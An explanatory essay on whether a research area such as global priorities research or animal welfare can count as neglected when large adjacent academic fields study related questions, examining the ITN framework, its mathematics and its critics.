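# Whether a research area can be called neglected when a large academic field already studies related questions

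## What does it mean to call a research area neglected?

Some philanthropists and career advisers use the ITN framework, which stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness, to choose which of the world's problems to work on. Importance is the good that would come of solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. In this framework, a problem is neglected when few people work on it or little money goes to it.

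People apply the framework to research areas as well as to diseases and charities. For research areas, one objection is that an area can seem to have almost no researchers under its own name while thousands of economists, ecologists, lawyers or scholars of international relations study closely related questions. Whether such an area counts as neglected depends on how one counts the existing work and on what "neglected" means.

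Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good.) Karnofsky's project grew into the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $5 billion in grants since 2014. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving writes in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that its staff now put more weight on importance and neglectedness than on tractability, partly because some causes that had looked intractable made surprising progress. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, uses a quantitative version that Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out in late 2014.

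### How the three factors fit together

A donor or researcher choosing between problems wants to know the marginal value of their contribution, which is the good that one more dollar or one more person would do given the resources already there. This is very hard to estimate directly for original research because nobody knows how long a discovery will take. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore splits marginal value into three ratios: importance, which it calls "scale"; tractability, which it calls "solvability"; and neglectedness.

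| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar |

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved", which appears in the first and second rows, and "% increase in resources", which appears in the second and third. The result is the good done per extra person or dollar.

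The same split is easier to examine in calculus. Let I be the importance of the problem, R the resources now going to it, and p(R) the share of the problem that those resources solve. Then

marginal value = I × dp/dR

where dp/dR is the extra share solved per extra unit of resources. Multiplying and dividing by R gives

marginal value = I × (R × dp/dR) × (1/R)

The term in the middle is tractability, the share solved per proportional increase in resources. The last term, 1/R, is neglectedness.

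How much weight 1/R deserves depends on the shape of p(R). Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that p(R) = a log R for some constant a. Every doubling of resources then solves the same further share of the problem, tractability stays fixed at a, and marginal value falls in exact proportion as R grows. Take two equally important problems, one with 10 researchers and one with 1,000, and let each doubling solve another 5 per cent of either. An eleventh researcher on the first problem solves about 0.69 per cent of it. Researcher number 1,001 on the second solves about 0.0072 per cent, some 95 times less. (The formula gives 100, because it treats the addition as very small.)

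If returns are instead constant, so that every researcher solves the same share c of the problem, then p(R) = cR and tractability is also cR. Tractability then rises as fast as 1/R falls, so a newcomer does as much good in a crowded field as in an empty one. For this reason, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) argue in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* that a high 1/R is a reason for extra work only where returns diminish, meaning that each added unit of work achieves less than the one before. They propose using leverage instead, which compares progress per unit of work now with average progress per unit over the whole solution, so a large field can still have high leverage.

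### Why returns might diminish

The usual explanation is that people take the best opportunities first. Charities, for example, send malaria treatments to the worst-hit regions first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* reports that expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars, while the cheapest life-saving programmes today cost around $3,000. For research, it cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which four economists found that crop science, medicine and chip-making all need more and more research effort to keep up their earlier pace. That evidence calls for some caution, because the chip figures count the researchers needed for each doubling of density. A doubling today adds far more transistors than one did in the 1970s, and returns measured in transistors added have not fallen.

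Cotton-Barratt gives a theoretical argument for logarithmic returns across a whole research field. It assumes that the field has many separate problems, whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to their usefulness. If ten problems take about 1 unit of work each, ten take about 10 and ten take about 100, then the first ten solutions take 10 units in total, the next ten take 100 and the ten after that take 1,000. This pattern holds roughly even if researchers don't know the best order in which to tackle the problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, they work on all the problems at once, and returns at 1,000 units of work are still about a quarter of those at 200, compared with the fifth predicted by the logarithmic rule. The approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

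*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) reaches a similar formula for a single problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt assumes that an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is the total spent on the problem so far. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. The three parts match importance (B), tractability (k) and neglectedness (1/z), though Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework. The match gives the framework some support, but 1/z comes from the assumption that someone who does not know how hard a problem is should give each further doubling of effort about the same chance of solving it.

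In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, Thomas Kwa (2022) notes that a roughly constant percentage of mathematical conjectures were resolved each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, so it is rough evidence for them.

Very small areas may be an exception to diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, and setup costs are one reason they might.

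### Few resources, or fewer than the problem deserves

The R in the formula is just a quantity, and the EA Forum's *Neglectedness* page likewise ties the term to the amount of resources a problem now receives. In ordinary speech, calling something neglected also implies that it deserves more attention. No research institute studies blisters from badly fitting shoes, but nobody calls them neglected, because they do not deserve an institute.

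Funders use both senses, sometimes within a few lines. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* states a preference for causes that get less attention from others, then asks which parts of a cause get little support relative to their importance. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Funding Criteria*, the funder's biomedical team often uses "neglected" to mean little funding relative to a disease's burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which measure the healthy life people lose to illness and early death. Berger's example is Strep A, a bacterial infection that kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but receives about a hundredth as much money for vaccine research. Berger adds that HIV/AIDS is also underfunded. Both diseases are therefore neglected relative to their importance, although HIV/AIDS is the more crowded problem in absolute terms.

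Anyone who mixes the senses by scoring neglectedness as resources per unit of burden, and then multiplies by importance as the framework requires, counts the burden twice.

The philosophical paper *Defining Neglected Disease* develops the second sense. It counts a disease as neglected to the extent that the disease significantly burdens some reasonably large population and meets one of two conditions: other populations already have widespread means to prevent, cure or mitigate it, or people would look for such means much more actively if the burden fell on those other populations. The standard of comparison is how the world treats other people's illnesses, which is at least partly observable and much easier to observe than what the problem deserves.

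The paper rejects a rival approach, found in work by Julian Reiss and Philip Kitcher, that measures neglect by research money per DALY. Its main example is yaws, an infection of the bones and soft tissue. Penicillin cures yaws, and India has had no new cases since 2004. Almost nobody funds research on yaws because earlier research succeeded. Patients still need the drug delivered to them, and the roughly $800 million it costs to develop a new medicine would probably help them more if it paid for distributing penicillin. The paper concedes that a version that needs no refrigeration or injection could be of some use, but hardly enough to make research the priority. In any research area, a small number of researchers may mean that the question already has a good enough answer, or that the obstacle to solving the problem is something other than missing knowledge.

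In a January 2026 forum post titled *Everything is neglected*, a user called Joey argued that almost every charitable cause is underfunded compared with an ideal world, because total giving has stayed near 2 per cent of income for decades and a dollar that one charity raises usually comes out of another's budget. Comparing a cause with better-funded ones is also of little help, since nearly every cause gets less money than something else, and Americans spend $15 billion a year on ice cream. Joey would compare a cause only with the alternatives that a donor is really considering. This is a sound objection to using "neglected" as a yes-or-no label, but a weaker objection to comparing funding ratios. Even if Strep A and HIV/AIDS both get less than they should, Strep A gets about a hundredth of the vaccine money for a similar number of deaths, and a donor can use that comparison.

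### Does a small budget mean a large marginal value?

80,000 Hours counts neglectedness in a cause's favour only if the resources are missing for bad reasons. For example, only a few institutes work on preventing the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the task is very hard. The condition matters more when other people are better informed. If all other donors shared one's values and knew as much, they would move their money to wherever it did most good until every funded cause was equally good at the margin. A small budget would then be no evidence that a funded cause deserved more money, and a budget of zero would be a bad sign. So one can infer high value from few resources only if other people are mistaken or care about different things. 80,000 Hours thinks they often do, and gives the interests of future generations as its main example.

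*Against neglectedness*, a November 2017 forum post by a user called Arepo, criticises the criterion itself, partly on algebraic grounds. If nobody works on a problem, any addition is an infinite percentage increase, and tractability is undefined. Arepo argues that because the middle terms cancel, anything could replace them and the equation would still hold. Percentage increases are also an odd measure of what a donor contributes, since adding $100 to $100,000 is an increase of 0.1 per cent, while adding $200 to $1 million is an increase of only 0.02 per cent.

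The remaining objections are factual, and they are stronger. Some work, such as developing a vaccine, brings no benefit until all of it is finished, so every necessary hour counts equally, early or late. Large problems contain more easy tasks, so their returns should fall more slowly. People in a crowded field may also have passed over its best opportunities. For example, Arepo counted 4 charities focused on factory farming among the 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list. Finally, a person's fit with a problem may matter more than how many others are working on it.

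The best reply in the comments answers the algebraic objection. The commenter points out that the terms are meant to cancel, because the goal is to estimate good done per dollar, and that splitting this into three parts is useful if people find the parts easier to estimate and compare than the whole. Division by zero occurs only when an area has no resources yet, and in that case one can use absolute amounts instead. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the factual objections. Another commenter addresses one of them, arguing that even if earlier arrivals chose their projects at random, they would have taken some of the best ones by chance, so a newcomer who chooses well still finds less left in a crowded field.

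A second argument for neglectedness rests on counterfactual impact and does not depend on diminishing returns. In an April 2026 forum post, Donny Feng argues that where few others are likely to come, one's work is less likely to duplicate what someone else would have done anyway. Arepo had already replied to a version of this argument in the comments, saying that what matters is how full a field is relative to its size, so a huge field that is one-third full leaves more room than a tiny one that is half full. But Arepo also conceded that neglectedness roughly tracks the value of entering a field when all else is equal, and objected mainly to giving it more weight than even a brief look at the actual options.

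A worked example by Cotton-Barratt shows why a heavily funded area can still be worth examining. He roughly assumed that nuclear fusion received $5 billion a year in funding, would produce $1,000 billion a year in benefits if it worked, and had an even chance of success by the time spending had grown a hundredfold. With these assumptions, the simplified formula gives an expected benefit of about $22 per extra dollar.

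### The missing rule for counting

Each of these calculations needs a figure for the work that already exists, but the framework has no rule for calculating it or for choosing the period it covers. For malaria nets, which last about two years, 80,000 Hours counts spending within those two years, but for a malaria vaccine it counts all the research ever done. The figure also depends on how the problem is defined, and 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by changing the definition. Some critics would count the work on a particular solution instead of the whole problem.

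When 80,000 Hours assesses how neglected a problem is, it usually counts only direct work, which people do with the aim of solving the problem, and leaves out work that helps by accident. For ageing, it counts only the specialised institutes, although general biomedical research gets much more money and probably produces most of the progress on ageing. The estimate of tractability is supposed to account for the work left out, because doubling the direct work will solve less of the problem if others have already tried many of the promising approaches. A weighted count of all the work should give roughly the same answer, as long as it is used for both neglectedness and tractability.

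The convention therefore relies on whoever scores tractability knowing about the adjacent field and lowering the score to account for it. If one person counts 10 researchers, another counts 1,000 by including the adjacent university departments, and neither adjusts tractability, their estimates of the value of one more researcher will differ by a factor of about 100.

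## Why might a large academic field show that an area is not neglected?

Critics who say that an area only looks neglected are usually making an argument about how people count. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How neglected a problem is depends on how much work people already do on it.
2. An adjacent field, meaning an established discipline that studies related questions, usually with other aims, has done a large amount of work close to the problem.
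3. People who assess neglectedness count only the work done under the problem's own name.
4. They therefore overstate how neglected it is.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post, applies this argument to research on controlling very advanced AI. A 2017 estimate had put the number of people working on that problem below 100. The post argues that academic computer scientists vastly outnumbered them, that some work on making AI more capable also makes present systems safer, and that some work on present systems will help with more advanced ones. It concludes that the area was less neglected than the headcounts implied, but that its priority probably stayed the same, because even the larger total was tiny next to the investment in making AI more capable. An area can therefore still be neglected even if an assessor has underestimated the work on it by a factor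 of five.

The third premise is broadly true of 80,000 Hours, but the conclusion follows only if the organization's tractability scores also fail to account for the adjacent work. The step from the second premise to the conclusion is weaker. Work can be close to a problem without helping to solve it, so the argument needs another premise about how the adjacent field's work affects the problem. Critics supply at least four different premises, often without saying which they mean.

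### Four versions of the argument

Some critics mean that the answers already exist. This is true only if someone in the adjacent field has answered the question that a donor or policymaker faces, or nearly answered it. A hundred papers that contradict one another would not be enough. Where the answers do exist, someone should read the literature and pass on what it contains instead of doing more research. Yaws is a similar case, because patients need penicillin delivered to them rather than more research into the disease.

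Others mean that the question is still open but the easy results have already been found. This holds only if the old field and the new area draw on the same ideas, methods and data, so that progress in one uses up opportunities in the other. The returns to a newcomer's work would then have diminished much more than the small number of people working directly on the area suggests. If the two share little more than a subject, the size of the old field is almost no guide to how many easy results remain in the new area.

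A third possibility is that the field would reach the question anyway. Its members would need some reason to take it up, such as prestige, funding or curiosity, and would have to do so before the answer stops being useful. If economists would solve a problem in 2035 and a newcomer solves it in 2030, the newcomer has made the answer available five years earlier, which may be worth a lot or very little. The 2020 post on AI also makes this argument. It describes the subject moving from the fringe of the internet into major universities, and suggests that ordinary academic incentives might eventually produce far more of the work than the dedicated organisations did.

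Finally, some critics think the boundary of an area is so arbitrary that no count of the people inside it means anything. Every field has blurred edges, so this argument holds only if equally reasonable boundaries give totals far enough apart to change how the problem compares with others, such as 20 researchers and 20,000 rather than 20 and 30.

### Research on how to choose between causes

The leading case is global priorities research, which asks how to do the most good with limited resources. Economists have studied the allocation of scarce resources for as long as economics has existed, so it seems odd to say that almost nobody works on this.

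An early version of 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research* called the area "very uncrowded". It counted three major organisations with annual budgets under $2 million, and compared this with the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on philanthropy and government aid. Its definition of the area included some policy think tanks and some parts of economics, but its count left out both. A later 80,000 Hours profile called the area "highly neglected" and put spending at $5 million to $10 million a year. Its table for 2015 lists four organisations with a combined $5 million to $6 million, of which Open Philanthropy accounted for $2.5 million. The profile says that some academic economists, and groups that run trials of particular policies, help indirectly, but it gives no figure for their contribution.

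A fuller picture of the surrounding disciplines comes from people inside the area. The Global Priorities Institute opened at the University of Oxford in 2018 to bring academics into this research. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, version 2.1, included an appendix of eleven closely related areas of academic research:

- the methods of cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis
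- economic indices that measure more than income or GDP
- infinite ethics and fairness between generations
- how to respond when equally competent people disagree
- how much morality can demand of a person
- population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist
- aversion to risk and to ambiguity
- moral uncertainty, or how to act when unsure which moral theory is right
- the value of information
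- how to combine evidence from different studies
- the psychology of altruistic decisions

Several of these fields are large and old. Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis, and the agenda's reading list includes the British Treasury's manual on it. The agenda acknowledges a substantial literature on both sides of whether policymakers should give less weight to people's welfare merely because it comes later, and asks what more anyone can add. Yet it describes its main subject, the idea that effects on the very distant future matter most, as underexplored in academia. It says that mainstream economists typically treat the far future as something nobody can reliably improve, and that models which discount the future make it relatively unimportant.

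So the institute thought the question could be neglected even though there were eleven related literatures. It presented those literatures as background and thought people trained in them would be especially good recruits.

### The gap that one insider found in 2020

*The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* appeared on the EA Forum in the same year. Its author, who had run London's effective altruism community from 2013 to 2017, had assumed that somebody was doing this research, but checked and found a "massive gaping hole". The author read organisations' plans and research agendas, without interviewing most of the organisations, and graded the movement's efforts on five kinds of research.

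| Kind of research | Mark out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Investigating and comparing a broad range of causes | 5 |
| Working out how priorities change under different ethical views | 0 |
| Prioritising with political power or media influence instead of money | 2 |
| Evidence on growth, policy and structural change, beyond randomised trials | 1 |
| Better evidence and reasoning about the long-term future | 6 |

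The total is 14 out of 50, or 28 per cent. These marks are one person's judgement of what effective altruists and a few organisations near them were doing, so they can't show that nobody else was doing the work. The post's author wanted better research on complex decisions under high uncertainty, but noted that a field called decision making under deep uncertainty already exists. Effective altruists rarely discussed this field, which is used in policy design, military planning and climate science, but it might fill part of the gap.

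A researcher at the Global Priorities Institute, evidently Philip Trammell, replied in the comments. Another commenter addresses him as Phil, and he mentions "my own paper on patient philanthropy". Trammell agreed that surprisingly little prioritisation research was going on, but warned that an overview like the one he was replying to might miss some of it. People usually look for a list of causes that evaluates and ranks each one, but Trammell thought that researchers who start on such a list typically conclude that it isn't the most helpful method.

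Trammell offered the comparison of a government weighing this year's GDP against this year's carbon emissions. Cutting emissions lowers consumption now and reduces climate damage later, but it also leaves less capital for coping with that damage and gives people next year more reason to allow emissions. The list of effects never ends, and the effects interact. Economists therefore build an integrated assessment model, a simplified model of the economy and climate together, and solve for the policy that best meets the government's chosen goal. Trammell suggested doing the same for altruists' choices and named two papers that did, one on whether philanthropists should give now or later and one on economic growth and existential risk. Neither looks like a ranking of causes, so someone searching for rankings would probably overlook both.

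A count based on names can miss people at the area's own institute as well as economists who have never heard of global priorities research. But the models still left a gap in the research. In the conversation that followed, a commenter pointed out that the models' results often depend heavily on numbers that nobody has estimated well, and asked whether anyone was estimating them. Trammell agreed that the theory would benefit from empirical work, but did not expect the institute's two new economists to take it up soon.

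### The research after the institute closed

Researchers later made some of the neglected connections. In 2022 Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute, published a paper in the journal *Synthese* on robust satisficing, the rule of choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of possible futures. The rule comes from work on deep uncertainty, a field that, according to the 2020 post, effective altruists had ignored.

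The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its *History of GPI* says that many of the institute's questions were relatively neglected within academia when it began, and that a wider community of researchers is expected to continue the work. The history lists papers in leading journals on discounting, population decline and the risks of AI, including several by affiliated economists.

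The area appears to have depended heavily on this one institute. A few months before it closed, a team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated in *Doing Prioritization Better* (2025) how ten organisations in or near effective altruism divided their prioritisation staff. Of about 220 full-time equivalents, 89 per cent compared options within a single cause, such as one malaria programme with another. Only 19.5 compared causes, and 15.8 of those were at the Global Priorities Institute. About 4 more compared individual projects across causes. In 2025, Coefficient Giving also wound down its team for prioritising among global catastrophic risks.

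Research continues on a smaller scale. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that uses several years of its own prioritisation research to divide donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Judged by the number of people working on it directly, the area is probably more neglected now than in 2024. But some of the institute's former staff and affiliates will be doing the same research in ordinary university departments, so they won't be counted in a survey of named organisations.

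### A related question is not the same question

The obvious reply to all four versions is that studying something related to a question is different from studying the question. *Why EAs researching mainstream topics can be useful*, another forum post, uses the example of war. Scholars have written about war for centuries, but someone deciding how much to prioritize work on war, and which of that work to support or avoid, needs answers to questions that most of those scholars never asked. According to the post, much existing research still bears on these questions, and in some cases people already know enough to decide.

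For global priorities research, this reply nearly refutes the claim that the answers already exist. A government can use cost-benefit analysis to compare two roads without learning whether its next million pounds would do more good in malaria control or in pandemic prevention. The literature on discounting does address a question that global priorities researchers ask, but decades of argument have not settled it. The best candidate for an existing answer is decision making under deep uncertainty, which offers worked-out methods for one of the five things requested in the 2020 post. Even there, somebody still has to apply the methods to the choice between causes. A critic can still defend the claim for a particular question by producing the answer, but not by pointing to the size of the field.

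The claim that the easy results have gone is stronger, because it doesn't require the questions to be identical. It is plausible for the theoretical parts of the area. Philosophers have worked on population ethics for several decades since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and they have probably thought of the straightforward ideas, whether or not they cared about choosing causes. The claim seems much less plausible for the applied parts. 80,000 Hours gave two examples of easy opportunities that remained: collecting experts' opinions on how severe different problems are, and gathering existing data on their scale, neglectedness and solvability. In other words, the established disciplines had produced much of the information needed, but nobody had put it together.

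The reply doesn't weaken the prediction that the field would reach the question anyway, because that prediction already grants that the field is studying something else today. The prediction depends on academics' incentives, and the evidence on those is mixed. The journal articles on the Global Priorities Institute's list show that leading economists and editors will take up some of these subjects. Some of that work would surely have appeared without the institute, because economists were arguing about discounting long before 2018. But the institute existed partly to encourage this interest, so its success can't show what academics would have done by themselves. According to an earlier version of its home page, its policy was to favour projects "unlikely to be otherwise made by the normal run of academic research".

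The prediction seems doubtful for practical comparisons between causes. 80,000 Hours' *Research into global priorities*, a guide to careers in the area, warns that academics have to choose topics they can publish, which are often not the most relevant to real decisions. Believing the prediction can also make it less likely to come true. The 2020 post on missing research suggests that people hesitate to start something they believe others are already doing, and that funders ask them how their project differs. The post on AI raises a similar concern that announcing victory too early would discourage investment.

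The reply assumes that people can tell a related question from the same one, so it cannot directly answer the remaining complaint, that the boundaries are arbitrary. Rethink Priorities' figures show why someone might doubt that assumption. Its team counted most of the Global Priorities Institute's staff as comparing causes because their theoretical work was useful for doing so, even though the institute generally did not compare causes by name. A stricter rule would have removed nearly all of them and left fewer than four people. A looser rule would have added university philosophers who work on the same theoretical problems. The team also first counted about three people at 80,000 Hours as comparing causes, then reclassified everyone there as working within a single cause after the organisation decided to concentrate on AI.

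In the comments on *Doing Prioritization Better*, one reader argued that the result depends on how finely people divide causes. A researcher who compares wild animals with farmed animals is comparing causes if the two count as separate causes, but is working within one cause if animal welfare counts as a single cause. The team answered that this researcher still isn't comparing animals with, say, nuclear security. The reader replied that by this standard, comparing present and future people would fall within the single cause of human welfare, although everyone treats it as a comparison of causes. The team accepted that several descriptions could be equally reasonable, but maintained that on any of them, few people were comparing broad areas.

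This is a good answer to the question of how to divide up causes, because the conclusion stays the same wherever one draws those lines. It doesn't help with the line between the area and the disciplines around it, since moving that line could plausibly change the total from about 20 people to thousands. Critics are right to ask for a rule for drawing it. But they can't use the lack of a rule to show that the area isn't neglected, because if that makes every count meaningless, their count of economists is meaningless too.

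## What does the comparison with animal welfare show?

One reply to critics who point to a large adjacent field is a comparison with animal welfare. Thousands of scientists study animals, and universities have departments of ecology, veterinary medicine and animal husbandry (the breeding, feeding and housing of livestock). Advocates nevertheless call animal welfare neglected. *Cause profile: animal welfare*, an introduction for effective altruists, rates it as neglected because less than 3 per cent of philanthropic funding goes to animals. That rating looks right despite the size of the surrounding sciences, so the size of an adjacent field can't alone determine whether an area is neglected.

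Critics can use the same comparison. Animal husbandry serves farmers, who want more meat, milk or eggs for their money, and what raises output can be bad for the animal. In *[6 of 6] “What would make you know it’s not working?”*, a forum discussion of the charity Wild Animal Initiative, one comment says that farming interests provide most of the money for veterinary medicine, and that hunters and anglers heavily populated wildlife management science until recently. Economists who study cost-benefit analysis have no comparable conflict with people who want to compare causes, so anyone who discounts those economists because of the animal comparison has to explain why the two cases are alike.

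How much the comparison supports either side depends on what "animal welfare" means, because campaigns for farmed animals, research on farmed animals and research on wild animals differ greatly in how neglected they are.

### A science that outsiders started

Scientists have long studied livestock, but the study of livestock welfare is fairly new. *Animal Welfare Centres* (Phillips and Molento, 2020) traces it to Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines*, a 1964 book about intensive farming in Britain. The book prompted the British government to set up a committee in 1965, whose report led to the "five freedoms", principles for the care of farm animals that farmers, advocates and scientists adopted around the world. Researchers founded a society for veterinary ethology, the study of animal behaviour, in 1966. Two early journals closed within a few years, and a charity started a lasting one, *Animal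 Welfare*, in 1992.

This history is relevant to the prediction that an established field will reach a neglected question anyway. Vets and animal scientists already had the animals, methods and data, but it took a campaigning book and a government inquiry to start the new science. Phillips and Molento write that veterinary researchers generally did not accept it well, despite its obvious relevance to them. But once public concern created demand for it, universities met that demand, and the number of publications grew exponentially.

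In May 2020, Phillips and Molento searched Web of Science, a large database of scientific publications, for "animal welfare" and its equivalents in more than 20 languages. They found 21,139 publications with the term in the title or abstract. The total is rough, since it includes anonymous editorials and leaves out relevant studies that never use the phrase, such as some on lameness in cows. Still, it is large enough to show that more than a few researchers study the welfare of farmed animals.

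Only about 8 per cent of those publications came from a centre with "animal welfare" in its name. The critics are therefore right that counting only such centres would miss most of the literature, including work by the University of Bristol's "animal welfare and behaviour" group, whose members publish under the name of the Centre for Behavioural Biology.

Phillips and Molento also looked at who funds the research. Of the 25 main funders of the named centres, 11 were industry bodies, such as Dairy Farmers of Canada. Among the main funders of publications from elsewhere, at most 1 in 25 was an industry body. The two scientists, who both work in welfare centres, worry that industry money may make it hard for a researcher to call for changes that the industry opposes. That is a reasonable concern about the centres, but most of the literature comes from outside them and depends mainly on government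 funders. So it would be unfair to dismiss this science as work done for the farming industry. Much of it seems to be aimed at better lives for farmed animals, which is also what the advocates want.

### Money for farmed animals

The claim that farmed animals are neglected rests mostly on how little money goes to changing the way farms treat them, since it can't rest on a lack of research. According to an older estimate by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), 3 per cent of American giving went to animals and 0.03 per cent to farm animals.

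Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* surveyed 211 organisations in 50 countries and found that they spent $259.6 million on farmed animal advocacy in 2024, about 30 per cent more than in 2021. Sigle (2026), in *The $120 Million Question*, written for the donor network Senterra Funders, puts worldwide donations at about $300 million a year. Americans gave $617.2 billion to all charities in 2025, according to Fore (2026) in *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million*, so the worldwide figure for farmed animals equals only about 0.05 per cent of American giving. Funding is growing quickly, however. Fore reports that donors with ties to the AI industry gave about $40 million to help farmed animals in the first seven months of 2026.

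Beef Central's *Animal activist funding surpasses $1 billion as groups increase coordination* (2026) reports a much larger figure from the Animal Agriculture Alliance, an American non-profit that defends livestock farming.

| Count | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stray Dog Institute | Spending on farmed animal advocacy by 211 organisations worldwide, 2024 | $259.6 million |
| Sigle | Yearly donations to farmed animal advocacy worldwide | about $300 million |
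| Beef Central | Total yearly revenue of the groups that the Alliance links to animal activism in the US | over $1.07 billion |

The Alliance says the groups spend much of this revenue on campaigns against animal farming. *Potential Animal Welfare intervention*, a short forum post, suggests otherwise. For the post, a language model scanned the public filings of the ASPCA, Humane World for Animals and similar American charities. Together they seemed to spend about $1 billion a year, mostly on pets, with less than 5 per cent going to farmed animals. This quick scan is weak evidence, but it agrees with the Stray Dog Institute's much more careful survey. It also explains how the Alliance could reach a figure about four times as high by counting whole budgets.

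A small budget matters only if more money would do more good. Sigle asked how much extra the four largest funds in the area could use well in 2026. The funds proposed $185.4 million. Sigle removed duplicates, weaker ideas and grants that the funds lacked the staff to make, which left about $120 million, an increase of 40 per cent in funding. The standard was loose, because a grant needed to do only about a tenth as much good per dollar as cage-free campaigns, which press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Sigle also manages grants at one of the four funds. The estimate shows that advocates have plans for the money, but it provides little evidence of how fast returns would fall.

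Farmed animal welfare is a large scientific field, but the cause is poorly funded. Scientists can show that hens suffer in cages without any farm removing the cages. This makes the comparison less useful for defending a research area as neglected, because the shortage in animal welfare is mainly of campaigning, while critics of a research area dispute whether research is scarce.

### Questions that 20,000 publications left open

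Some animal advocates also think the existing science does not supply the research they need. One is matthes, a forum user who left computer science for animal welfare and then stopped donating to animal welfare charities. In *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, matthes (2026) looked for evidence on three prominent programmes and found less than expected.

The Shrimp Welfare Project runs one of these, giving producers free equipment for stunning shrimp with electricity before slaughter. When the first producer signed up in 2023, matthes could find only one study that had tested electric shock on that species, and it used six shrimp for each method. A second study, released in 2026, used between four and six. In matthes's view, neither can show with any confidence whether a shock followed by ice slurry is better than a cold enough slurry alone. The charity replied in the comments on *animal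 welfare has an evidence problem* that small samples can be adequate when effects are large. It said it also relies on observations from farms, many of which it must keep confidential for its industry partners.

There is plenty of data on hens. matthes cites a study of one American farm where more than twice as many hens died in a cage-free aviary as in cages. A later analysis covered over 6,000 flocks in 16 countries, but matthes doubts it shows that the gap has closed. A researcher at the Welfare Footprint Institute who signs as Cynthia replies that the American Egg Board paid for the farm study, that its design favoured cages, and that deaths fall as farmers gain experience with cage-free housing.

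Cynthia also explains why the argument is about deaths. Farms routinely record deaths because deaths cost them money, but they have no such reason to record fear or frustration. A hen can survive to the end of her productive life in very poor health. So even this large body of data partly reflects what matters to egg producers.

matthes concludes that giving money to animal welfare science in general would produce scattered results, and that advocates should found organisations to choose the questions and run the studies themselves. Advocacy groups spend little on this at present. In the Stray Dog Institute's survey, network building came second among all types of work with just over $21 million, so research must have received less than that. Jill Mackay, who studies animal welfare at the University of Edinburgh, welcomed the post but thought it had missed something. Mackay finds that the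 field often needs research on human behaviour more than basic biology, and that it has been slow to deal with the reproducibility crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not hold up when others repeat the work.

Some gaps are even more basic. Lewis Bollard, who leads farm animal welfare work at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Windfall* (2026) that fish farmers raise between 170 billion and 700 billion fish a year just to feed to mandarin fish. The range is so wide because nobody has counted them properly.

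These cases are evidence against the claim that the answers already exist, even in a field that largely shares the advocates' aim. The evidence is more mixed on whether the easy results have already been found. Scientists have compared housing systems for hens for decades, so a newcomer would probably struggle to find a simple experiment nobody has tried, but one modest study could double the published evidence on shrimp. Both animals belong to the same field, so its total size is a poor guide to how much easy work remains on either.

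### The economists who were already there

In *Why isn’t there an economics of animal welfare field?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2024) raised the question of neglect within economics. He pointed out that animal welfare had no journal, association or JEL code, the label economists use to classify their papers by topic. Cultural economics and defence economics had become small fields decades earlier. Cowen knew that agricultural economists published plenty on animal welfare, but wrote that in the profession's ranking this "just doesn't count", though he conceded that this was unfair.

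Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist who had worked on the subject for more than a decade, was amused. In *Animal welfare as a field of economics*, he replied that the work may not have earned academic status, but it had mattered in policy, law, farming and agribusiness. He listed examples, starting with *Compassion by the Pound*, a 2011 book he wrote with Bailey Norwood. Other works use auctions to find out what people will pay for pork and eggs from animals kept in different conditions, or examine why people vote for cage-free eggs but don't buy them.

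Cowen and Lusk hardly disagree about the facts. Cowen looked for a recognised field and found none, but Lusk could name many papers. Lusk's answer is the relevant one for judging how much work exists. An assessor who searched for a journal of animal welfare economics would have wrongly concluded that there was no work at all.

It is less clear whether the papers answer the right question. *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics* criticizes economists for usually ignoring animals and otherwise valuing them only for their use to humans. Much of Lusk's list fits this description. If a shopper will pay 50 cents more for cage-free eggs, that shows how much the shopper cares, but not how much the hen gains. An advocate choosing between a ballot measure and a campaign aimed at supermarkets may need this kind of study, but it would be much less useful to a government analyst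 who wants to include the hens' own suffering in a cost-benefit calculation. At least one paper on the list, on speciesism and altruism, comes closer to addressing the analyst's problem.

Cowen expects the field to appear, reasoning half-seriously that "if an economics subfield can exist, it will", and thinks a paper or two by well-known economists in a top journal might be enough to start it. If he is right, someone who enters now mainly makes the work happen sooner. But the same opportunity existed in 2011, when Lusk and Norwood published their book, and 13 years later the prospect of citations had still not led economists to form a field.

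### Wild animals in the journals

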